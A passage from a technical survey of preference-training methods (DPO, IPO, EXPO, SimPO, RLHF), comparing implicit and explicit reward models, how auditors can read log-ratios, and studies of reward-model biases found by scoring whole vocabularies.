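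The same reasoning suggests that DPO needs more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token replies in which the reward depends on k out of d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than d/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, that is 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants. But achieving the smaller error requires searching for the best set of k features, which is impractical when there are many. For a practical method, they prove only an error of about √(k log d / n), which is no better than d/n at the sample sizes where DPO's limit applies. The theorem therefore shows that such a gap can exist, but experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary reward-model training achieves it.

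They tested the table's predictions in small experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on a dataset of safety comparisons. Another model of the same family supplied the true reward. To weaken the assistant, they froze the first half of its layers, and to weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO when only the assistant was weak and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being less expressive than the assistant.

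### When one reply always wins

Even if an assistant can produce any distribution, the fitted margin between B and A has no upper limit when every labeller prefers B. The same is true when each pair has only one judgement.

With DPO, changing β changes how far the log-ratios must move to reach a given margin, but there is no longer a margin at which training should stop. At the minimum, A has a probability of zero whether β is 0.01 or 100. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, show that the solution then doesn't depend on the reference model, for DPO and a wider family of related losses. They point out that a dataset with two replies and one label per prompt has this form, and that some public datasets look like that. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes deterministic preferences as the usual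 case.

An explicit reward model minimises the same loss, so its ideal margin is infinite too, and infinite rewards would overwhelm any KL penalty. In practice its scores stay finite. Developers can stop training when accuracy on held-back pairs no longer improves, and weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at each step, discourages extreme scores. The reinforcement learning stage then works with a fixed margin, and β again determines how far the assistant moves. If that margin is 4, the optimal assistant's log-odds move by 4 when β is 1 and by 8 when β is 0.5.

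A developer who stopped DPO at a margin of 4 would get the same log-odds on that pair. But DPO has only one training run, so a single stopping point limits both the fitted reward and how far the assistant moves. A developer might choose that point for the quality of the assistant's replies, without looking at the margins. A very large implicit margin on a pair with one label may reflect the length of training more than the strength of anyone's preference.

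Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, explains their reasoning. The general objective maximises the average of some function Ψ(p), minus a KL penalty, where p is the chance that a labeller prefers the assistant's reply to a competing one. Under Bradley-Terry, choosing Ψ(p) = log[p/(1 − p)] leads to the same optimum as DPO. That function goes to infinity as p approaches 1, so raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases Ψ as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, so the first change increases Ψ by 0.009 and the second by 0.41.

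The resulting loss for a pair is

L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the log-ratio of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. This is a parabola with its lowest point at h = 1/(2β), so the log-ratios have a finite target even if the labellers are unanimous. The target is 5 when β is 0.1 and 0.5 when β is 1. The survey reports that in a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

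An auditor has to read an IPO assistant's log-ratios differently from a DPO assistant's. If labellers choose y⁺ with frequency q, the average IPO loss on that pair is lowest when βh = q − ½. A reply that wins 88% of the time therefore has a margin of 0.38, compared with 2 under DPO. Applying the logistic function to 0.38 would give a win rate of 59% instead of 88%, and even a reply that every labeller chose would get only 62%. With more than two replies, a reply's reward also depends on which others it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses this reward as the reply's average win rate against replies from a sampling distribution, so a developer can change it by sampling different competitors, even if labellers' preferences stay the same.

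### The same pull on good prompts and bad ones

Besides objecting to deterministic labels, Hu and colleagues argue that DPO and IPO can't preserve an assistant's behaviour where it is already right. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two replies 73% of the time and labellers also choose that reply 73% of the time. The reward margin and the reference model's log-odds are then both 1. The DPO optimum divides the margin by β and adds the result to the reference log-odds. With β at 1, the log-odds rise to 2, and the model gives the better reply 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, they rise to 11, and the model almost never gives the other reply.

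Hu and colleagues prove a general result for losses that depend on the assistant only through its change from the reference model, a family that includes DPO and IPO. If such a loss improves the assistant on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must make the assistant worse on prompts where the reference model was ideal. A larger penalty β reduces both the improvement and the damage. When they varied β in a synthetic test with one prompt of each kind, DPO and IPO both showed this trade-off.

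The argument depends on Hu and colleagues' definition of an ideal assistant as one that gives replies in proportion to labellers' preferences. That makes sense for a choice between two good poems, but if 27% of labellers prefer a wrong answer, an assistant that matched them would be wrong 27% of the time. RLHF also moves the assistant from 73% to 88% in the example, because its optimum follows the same formula. The objection is therefore to the objective that the two methods share, and it applies to explicit and implicit rewards alike.

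Their alternative, EXPO, does change what an auditor should measure. One version of its loss is

L = log[ 1 + π(y⁻ | x)/π(y⁺ | x) ] + λ · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

averaged over the pairs and prompts. The first term fits the assistant's own odds to the labellers' choices, without dividing by the reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the 73% example, EXPO leaves the assistant unchanged and the log-ratio is zero. An auditor who interpreted that as an implicit reward would conclude that the labellers were indifferent. The assistant's odds give the correct answer.

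Hu and colleagues add that early stopping and weight decay help explain why a DPO assistant still resembles its reference model, even though the theory for single labels predicts that the reference should have no influence. These techniques also obscure DPO's connection with RLHF, since the derivation assumes an unconstrained search. The β in a configuration file may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly training kept the assistant close to its reference model.

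### Does the optimum have to prefer the preferred reply?

Yang and colleagues propose the condition that the RLHF optimum must favour every preferred reply, and a single pair is enough to test it. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of correcting a user rather than flattering them are −3, so it corrects about 5% of the time. If the reward margin in favour of correction is 1 and β is 1, the RLHF optimum has log-odds of −3 + 1 = −2. The assistant then corrects only 12% of the time, which violates the condition.

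Labellers who follow Bradley-Terry choose the correction 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(δ + 3) = 0.73, where δ is the assistant's log-odds. This gives δ = −2 again, so both methods have the same optimum even though the condition fails. Moving the assistant to even odds would raise the average loss from 0.58 to 0.86.

When labels are one-sided, DPO and RLHF have different optima. DPO's optimum would always correct the user, while an RLHF assistant trained on the true reward would still flatter the user 88% of the time, so this difference is a strange basis for saying that DPO misaligns assistants.

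Both RLHF and DPO shift the odds from where the reference model set them, and their theorem shows that neither guarantees that the preferred reply will end up more likely than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can leave the preferred reply less likely, because they consider this the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The same trade-off is built into DPO when the label frequencies follow Bradley-Terry.

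The argument about gradients is stronger, because real training stops after a limited number of steps. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)), where δ and δ_ref are the log-odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one under the assistant and the reference model. This weight starts at 0.5 and falls as the assistant improves on its reference. With β at 0.1 and δ_ref at −3, the weight is still 0.43 when the assistant becomes equally likely to give either reply, so training has hardly slowed. With δ_ref at −47, the weight at that point is 0.009. A training run could easily end with the assistant better than its reference on such a pair but still more likely to give the rejected reply.

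Large gaps of this kind are common. On a preference dataset for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 47 in the reference log-odds. With β at 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violated their condition. But these figures come from the log-probabilities of whole replies, which fall with each added token, so a gap of 47 may reflect a difference in length more than a preference for bad answers. A violation rate near one half is also roughly what we would expect if the reference model's log-odds were nearly unrelated to the labels.

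In another experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected replies from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. They compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which requires an extra margin that is larger for replies to which the reference model assigns low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges replies against a baseline, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17%, 15% and 16%, and CPO's were 28%, 27% and 24%. During training, DPO also left more pairs for which the assistant had improved on the reference model but still favoured the rejected reply. The results support the claim that DPO performs poorly with a bad reference model, but they don't show that RLHF would do better, because Yang and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant from the same reference models.

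For the assistant with log-odds of −2, the log-ratio gives a margin of 1 in favour of correction, yet about 88 of 100 sampled replies flatter the user. An auditor looking for a fault in the preference data needs the log-ratio, which shows that training discouraged flattery, while someone deciding whether to release the assistant needs the rate of flattery in its replies. CPO complicates the use of the log-ratio, because its extra margin can enlarge the log-ratio even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

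### Training with no matching KL term

An auditor can still compute the log-ratio when training had no matching KL term, but the result is only the reward that a KL-penalised method would have needed to produce the same change. The actual training may not have used any similar reward.

Reference-free losses are one case. SimPO scores a reply by its average log-probability per token,

s(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y | x)

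where |y| is the number of tokens, and trains the preferred reply to score higher than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues describe this as a heuristic that no KL-penalised objective implies. The usual log-ratio can even reverse what SimPO has learned. Suppose training raises a preferred reply of 10 tokens from a log-probability of −20 to −15, and a rejected reply of 100 tokens from −200 to −190. Both averages began at −2. They are now −1.5 and −1.9, so the loss has done what it was designed to do. But the log-ratios are 5 and 10, which favour the rejected reply. Dividing each by the length gives 0.5 and 0.1 and restores the right order. For SimPO, β times the log-ratio per token is exactly the change in the reply's score since training began.

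Without a KL penalty, the optimal assistant in reinforcement learning puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, so its log-ratios are not finite. An auditor's measurements therefore depend on the path training took and where it stopped. Gopalan and colleagues show that when β is large, the RLHF optimum is approximately one natural-gradient step of size 1/β from the reference model. (A natural gradient accounts for how much each weight affects the assistant's distribution.) A short unpenalised run of natural-gradient training would end in nearly the same place, and an unrestricted assistant's log-ratios would rise in proportion to the rewards during that run.

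An ordinary gradient step gives a different result. In the earlier example, replies A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the assistant has a separate weight for each reply, the gradient for each weight is the reply's current probability times its advantage over the average reward of 0.7. The first step therefore changes the log-odds of B over A and of C over B in the ratio 0.44 to 0.17, although the two reward margins are equal. These changes rank the replies correctly but understate C's margin over B relative to B's margin over A, because C is rare and the assistant learns about it slowly. Verifiable rewards create a further ambiguity. If every correct solution earns the same reward, a difference in log-ratio between two correct solutions comes from which solutions the assistant happened to sample and from how changes to one reply affect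 others, rather than from a difference in reward.

With several stages in a row, the log-ratios add up. If a stage with reward r₁ and penalty β₁ starts from π₀, and a second stage with r₂ and β₂ starts from the result and uses it as the reference, the final assistant satisfies

log(π₂/π₀) = r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + a term that depends only on the prompt

provided both stages reach their optima. Suppose DPO with β₁ at 0.1 gives flattery a margin of 0.3, which adds 3 to its log-odds. Reinforcement learning with β₂ at 0.05 then gives it a margin of −0.2, which subtracts 4. An auditor with only the first and last models finds a change of −1 and concludes that training discouraged flattery, although the preference pairs encouraged it. Not knowing β is also more serious here. After one stage it affects only the scale of the margins, but after two it determines how much each reward contributes to the total.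 A stage of supervised fine-tuning adds its own change to the sum without having any reward to recover.

The result also depends on which model the last KL penalty uses as its reference. If the reference is the original π₀ instead of the latest checkpoint, the exact optimum is proportional to π₀ exp(r₂/β₂) and does not depend on the first reward. Any trace of the earlier preference training would then remain only because the last stage stopped before reaching its optimum or could not reach it.

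## Explicit and implicit rewards trained on the same data

The previous section covered departures caused by limits on the networks, the labels or the training. The two kinds of reward can also disagree when they start from the same model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal activity after the whole reply, while the implicit reward adds up log-probabilities token by token. This difference is enough to make them rank reworded replies differently.

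### DPO assistants as judges

Researchers first noticed the gap between explicit and implicit rewards when they used DPO assistants to rank replies. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On held-back pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so neither kind had an advantage. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate more than 90% of the time, though usually by a small margin. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

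Two narrower tests changed one thing at a time. One trained both rewards on summaries of Reddit posts, then had them rank summaries of news articles. The other kept the prompts the same but used replies written by Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. Training on its rankings also improved an assistant less. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma 2B assistant already trained with DPO and ran two more rounds, in which a reward ranked new replies and the assistant learned from the ranking. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

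Lambert's RewardBench ranked DPO assistants alongside ordinary reward models. Swamy and colleagues cite the top of its leaderboard as further evidence that ordinary reward models generalise better. On a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the DPO version of Ai2's Tülu 3 8B averages 55.4, while two reward models from Skywork average 64.7 and 70.0. Tülu and the lower-scoring Skywork model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B family but were trained on different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reward type.

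Benchmarks also differ in how they compute the implicit reward. When the reference model is missing, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets π_ref to 1 for every reply, which leaves only the assistant's own probability. This score favours short and common replies, whether or not preference training made them more likely.

### One network, two scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, removed most of these confounds. They trained both rewards from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and learning rate, and checked that the training losses ended up roughly equal. The explicit reward is

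r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden representation, a list of numbers the network produces after processing the prompt and the reply. Training produces a list of weights u, and the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), as before.

To see how each reward generalises, Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on a pair (y⁺, y⁻) changes the reward of some other reply y′ to some other prompt x′. They held the representations fixed. For the explicit reward, the change is

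Δr(x′, y′) = ηg × h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

where η is the learning rate and g is larger when the reward ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward of y′ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred reply's than with the rejected one's. The words themselves don't appear in the formula. Since representations in pretrained models tend to reflect meaning, a reply can gain from a training pair with which it shares no words.

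For the implicit reward, the general formula is long, but it becomes short when every reply is a single token:

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ ηgβ² × [ h(x′) · h(x) ] × [ 1(y′ = y⁺) − 1(y′ = y⁻) − π(y⁺ | x′) + π(y⁻ | x′) ]

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula now uses similarity only between prompts. For replies, it depends on whether y′ is the exact token that the labeller preferred or rejected. The last two terms are the same for every y′ and arise because the probabilities must still add up to one.

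Suppose a prompt has four possible replies, "yes", "sure", "no" and "never", and a labeller prefers "yes" to "no". The representation is a single number for agreement, and the step sizes make the explicit and implicit rewards change by similar amounts on the training pair.

| Reply | Probability before | Representation | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
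| yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| sure | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| no | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

The explicit reward is now 0.16 higher for "sure" than for "never". The implicit reward of "sure" has fallen, although the labeller chose the answer with the same meaning. Only the difference between two rewards indicates a preference, and the implicit reward of "never" has fallen by exactly the same amount, so training has added nothing to the implicit reward about which of the two is better.

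### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove that this tie persists however long training lasts, under restrictive assumptions. They assume that the representations stay fixed, so training changes only u for the explicit reward and only the matrix that turns representations into token probabilities for the implicit reward. In their setting, every reply is a single token, and the replies in the test pairs never appeared as replies in training. They also assume that each kind of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly and that gradient descent takes sufficiently small steps.

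Both rewards then reach perfect accuracy on the training pairs, but the implicit reward stays at exactly 50% on the test pairs. It scores each of them as a tie, and a tie counts as half a correct answer.

Under the theorem, the explicit reward eventually ranks a test pair correctly if the direction that separates preferred from rejected training replies by the widest margin does. This does not guarantee that the explicit reward will succeed. It generalises if the pretrained model represents "sure" much as it represents "yes", but it can fail too if the representations are badly organised.

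Ordinary training also changes the representations, so learning about "yes" could affect "sure" through the shared layers of the network. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this adds terms to their formulas and rely on experiments to show that the effect still occurs. The theorem also depends on the replies being new. They note that Im and Li had proved, under similar conditions, that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the replies stay the same.

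### Agreeing in different words

With longer replies, an implicit reward can rank new replies in the wrong order rather than just tie them. The general formula compares every token in the new reply with every token in the training replies. When two tokens match and their contexts are similar, a preferred training reply raises the new reply's reward. When the tokens differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, as with "yes" and "sure", the effect can reverse. Training can then lower the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred reply and raise it for a paraphrase of the rejected one.

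Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with, using 80 for training and 40 for testing. The preferred replies agreed in one of four wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected replies disagreed in one of four others, such as "My judgement: no". The researchers started from four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained all the weights. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly, even on new statements.

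The test then used paraphrases of the replies. The agreeing ones were "My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely", and the disagreeing ones were "I lean toward nope" and "I lean toward not really". The explicit reward's accuracy was still 1. The implicit reward's accuracy was 0.022 on the training statements and 0.019 on the new ones, so it scored the disagreeing paraphrase higher almost every time.

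The choice of sentences probably exaggerates the effect. Both agreeing paraphrases start with "My", as do two of the four rejected training replies but none of the preferred ones. Training that makes "My" a less likely opening would therefore lower the implicit reward of both agreeing paraphrases. The implicit reward would still be relying on surface wording, as Razin and colleagues claim, but not necessarily reversing the ranking of paraphrases systematically. The test also has only two paraphrases on each side, so it repeats the same four comparisons across many statements.

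### Chat, mathematics and code

In their larger experiments, Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each configuration three times. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the UltraFeedback test replies or translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

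The table gives the average accuracy over the six models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held back | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
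| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held back | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, held back | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit reward won all 18 matched comparisons on the paraphrases. But it also won all 18 on the original replies, and by nearly the same amount. Paraphrasing cost the explicit reward 6.5 points and the implicit reward 6.7, while translation into French cost the explicit reward 10.7 and the implicit reward only 3.0. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set is already a test of wording, because its replies express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but it means that the chat results show an implicit reward that is weaker throughout, not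 one that suffers unusually from rewording. (An implicit reward at 64.6% also has less to lose before it reaches chance.)

The explicit and implicit rewards differed most in mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, both were almost perfect on held-out pairs, but on the RewardBench problems the explicit reward stayed at 98.8% while the implicit reward fell to 51.5%. Razin and colleagues count this as a change of wording within one subject. That description fits less well here than it does for the paraphrases, because RewardBench supplies a separate collection of solutions. Sensitivity to wording alone also doesn't explain why the implicit reward did much better on the same problems, at 73.7%, after training on chat.

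The implicit reward was often more accurate when the test subject differed from the training subject. It did better on code after both kinds of training, and on RewardBench mathematics after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work, but these results show that the explicit reward does not always generalise better.

Changing other parts of the setup did not remove the difference between the two rewards. An explicit reward that averaged the representations at every token behaved like the usual one, and an implicit reward trained without a reference model had the same weaknesses as the one with it. Different learning rates and values of β did not change the pattern either. Another variant asks the language model whether a reply is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 66.7% on the UltraFeedback paraphrases and, after training on RewardMATH,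 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. So a reward based on token probabilities can still work on reworded replies. The difficulty arises when the reward is computed from the probabilities of the reply's own tokens.

Assistants with lighter preference training may depend less on particular words than these models do. The chat runs made five passes through the data, compared with two in Lin and colleagues' DPO runs, and their training loss fell below 0.04. If every pair had the same margin, a loss of 0.04 would correspond to a margin of about 3.2, or a log-ratio difference of about 320 at β = 0.01.

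### Judging replies and writing them

Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because judging replies is often easier to learn than writing them. The same pairs might be enough to train a good explicit reward model but not a good DPO assistant.

The experiments used Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts. An explicit reward model, a DPO assistant and a version of DPO without a reference model were all trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The explicit reward model ranked held-out pairs most accurately, followed by the reference-free version and then DPO. The explicit reward model could also improve the DPO assistant without new human judgements. The assistant wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and another round of DPO on those pairs raised the assistant's win rate.

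If the explanation is correct, the benefit should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, the extra round added only about 1 point to the win rate. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the new one in the same order. To judge by that metric, a model has to know the human summary, and a model that knows it can write it out. Here the extra round gave no improvement. However, ROUGE-L rewards exact word choice, and an implicit reward should do relatively well at that on Razin and colleagues' account too, so this test doesn't separate the two explanations.

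*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, reports that generating good answers is usually harder than telling good from bad, and that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well. It also attributes inefficient learning to the large vocabulary, in which most tokens are rare. It proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities.

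In the four-reply example, removing the normalisation would stop "sure" from falling when "yes" rises. But "sure" and "never" would still tie, since neither raw score would change. An auditor also could no longer read the score as the change in how likely the assistant is to give a reply.

Razin and colleagues dispute that a model must learn to generate correct answers before its implicit reward can identify them. The implicit reward depends on how much a reply's probability has changed from the reference model, not on how high it is. Suppose the correct answers to a problem have a combined probability of one in a trillion under the reference model. With β at 0.1, multiplying their odds by exp(10), about 22,000, ranks them above every wrong answer by a margin of 1. The assistant still produces a correct answer only about twice in 100 million attempts.

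Razin and colleagues tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The preferred reply listed the vertices in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected reply did not. Both reward models started from Pythia 1B and were trained on 1,000 graphs. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward 98.0%. When asked for one route per graph, the assistant from which the implicit reward is computed produced no correct cycle for any training or test graph.

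That is a clear counterexample to the claim that judging by implicit reward requires the ability to generate, but it leaves several other questions open. Checking a route means looking up each step in the list of edges, which suits a score that adds up tokens. Judging an essay may not divide up so neatly. Both replies in each pair also had the same fixed format and the same ten vertices, so wording could not mislead either reward. And Swamy and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much data it takes to train a good assistant. Razin and colleagues allow that the difficulty of generation may help explain why RLHF assistants outperform DPO ones, but they reject it as an explanation for the accuracy of the implicit reward.

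### Wording the probes

Low accuracy on paraphrases makes the implicit reward a worse judge, but it can still describe the assistant correctly. In the four-reply example, it scores "sure" and "never" equally because training left the odds between them unchanged. The tie is a fact about the assistant, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the labellers were indifferent between agreement and disagreement, or that the assistant had learned nothing about agreeing.

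An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, as Lambert suggests, could mislead an auditor in the opposite way. In the agree/disagree experiment, it would have shown a preference for agreement in every wording tested, while the directly trained model had shifted towards the disagreeing paraphrases.

A single pair of replies is a poor test of an implicit reward. Suppose an auditor compares a reply that praises the user's clear thinking with one that corrects the arithmetic, and finds a margin of 0.35 in favor of the praise. Three more versions of the same contrast, with both replies reworded, give margins of 0.02, −0.04 and 0.01. Training has promoted one flattering phrase, but the first result alone would have suggested a general preference for flattery. Four margins near 0.3 would support that broader conclusion.

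The paraphrases also need care, as the sentences that began with "My" illustrate. If all the flattering versions open one way and all the corrections another, the margin may come from the opening. The auditor can avoid this by using each opening once with praise and once with a correction, and keeping the lengths similar. It also makes sense to include phrases sampled from the assistant, because even text that users will almost never see can have a large log-ratio.

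Explicit reward models call for varied wording too, since the accuracy of those trained on UltraFeedback fell from 75% to 69% on paraphrases.

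## Scoring every word in a reward model's vocabulary

An auditor who writes the replies to be scored can find only the preferences that those replies reveal. If the replies are one-word answers, the auditor can score a model's whole vocabulary, because it is finite. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They paired the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with every token in a reward model's vocabulary, one at a time, and sorted the tokens by score. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

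One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47). The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest (3.36), with "LOVE" close behind (3.25). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that 0.11 margin corresponds to only a 53% chance that a person would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

The lowest scores were more worrying. The Llama-based model scored ".assertFalse", a piece of code, lowest and "homosexuals" second lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in replies that labellers rejected as harmful, and that the model therefore learns to mark down the words themselves. They also compared the ten models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers rank things from Wikipedia against each other. "Black people" came about 200th of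 more than 7,000 items in the volunteers' ranking and about 6,600th, on average, in the models'. The volunteers aren't a representative sample, but an auditor would want to investigate a gap of that size. Scoring every word also finds items that few auditors would have thought to test, such as ".assertFalse".

### What one word can and can't reveal

A reward model gives every reply a single score, so scoring each token in the vocabulary as a complete reply is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer to a prompt. Each token needs its own pass through the network, but the texts are short enough that 128,000 passes are manageable. Scoring every two-token answer would take about 16 billion passes.

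For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. With the Gemma-based model, it found "** LIFE." (the asterisks are formatting marks for bold text), which scored 9.45, about twice as much as the best single token. A longer answer can therefore score much higher than any single token, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the highest-scoring one. Many of its results were ungrammatical strings that an assistant would be unlikely to write.

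Some faults only show in longer replies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A one-word answer can't be padded, and it has no room to praise a user's faulty arithmetic, so an auditor would learn little about flattery from scoring single words.

Even for single words, a high score is weak evidence that the model values what the word describes. "Sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own, scored well as both the greatest thing ever and the worst. So did evasive answers such as "depends". Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" question and seven for the "worst". An auditor who asked only about the greatest thing could mistake any of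 these effects for a value.

### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues returned to the contrast between "freedom" and "love" with more prompts and a way of grouping the words. They combined three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for one word to make 27 questions about the best thing and 27 about the worst. They took the words from two lists that psychologists had compiled by hand. One covers the "Big Two" dimensions of agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends"). The other, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

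Searching the full vocabulary for every question would have taken nearly 14 million passes for each Gemma-based model, so this part of the study scored only the listed words. It used ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Christian and colleagues compared ranks instead of raw scores, which is sensible because each reward model has its own scale. In the 2025 search, average scores ranged from −30 to 17 across models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, avoid comparing margins between models for the same reason.

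On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that scored relationship words higher, perhaps because they are common, would do so for both questions.

The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

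The results for the second list are harder to interpret. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference was in the same direction for both questions, as it would be if one group of models scored those words higher whatever the question.

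All 54 prompts are also versions of one question and its opposite. They show that the result holds when the question is reworded, but a different kind of question could give a different result. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the prompt affected the results when they tested whether reward models prefer the more pleasant of two situations. A leading 70-billion-parameter model was right 42% of the time with their standard prompt and 69% of the time when the prompt explicitly asked for a pleasant situation.

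### Changing the base model and keeping the data

The comparison of published reward models can't establish that the base model causes the difference, because the three largest models in the sample were all built on Gemma and most of the developers used their own data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore trained reward models themselves, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each pair of runs used the same preference data, Bradley-Terry loss and settings. They saved the models every 1,000 steps and repeated the search on each saved copy.

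When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but never closed. As expected, the Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower.

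To see whether more data would help, they trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data mattered little, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma, and its gap from Llama persisted at the largest quantity. During the Skywork run, that gap seemed to widen, if anything.

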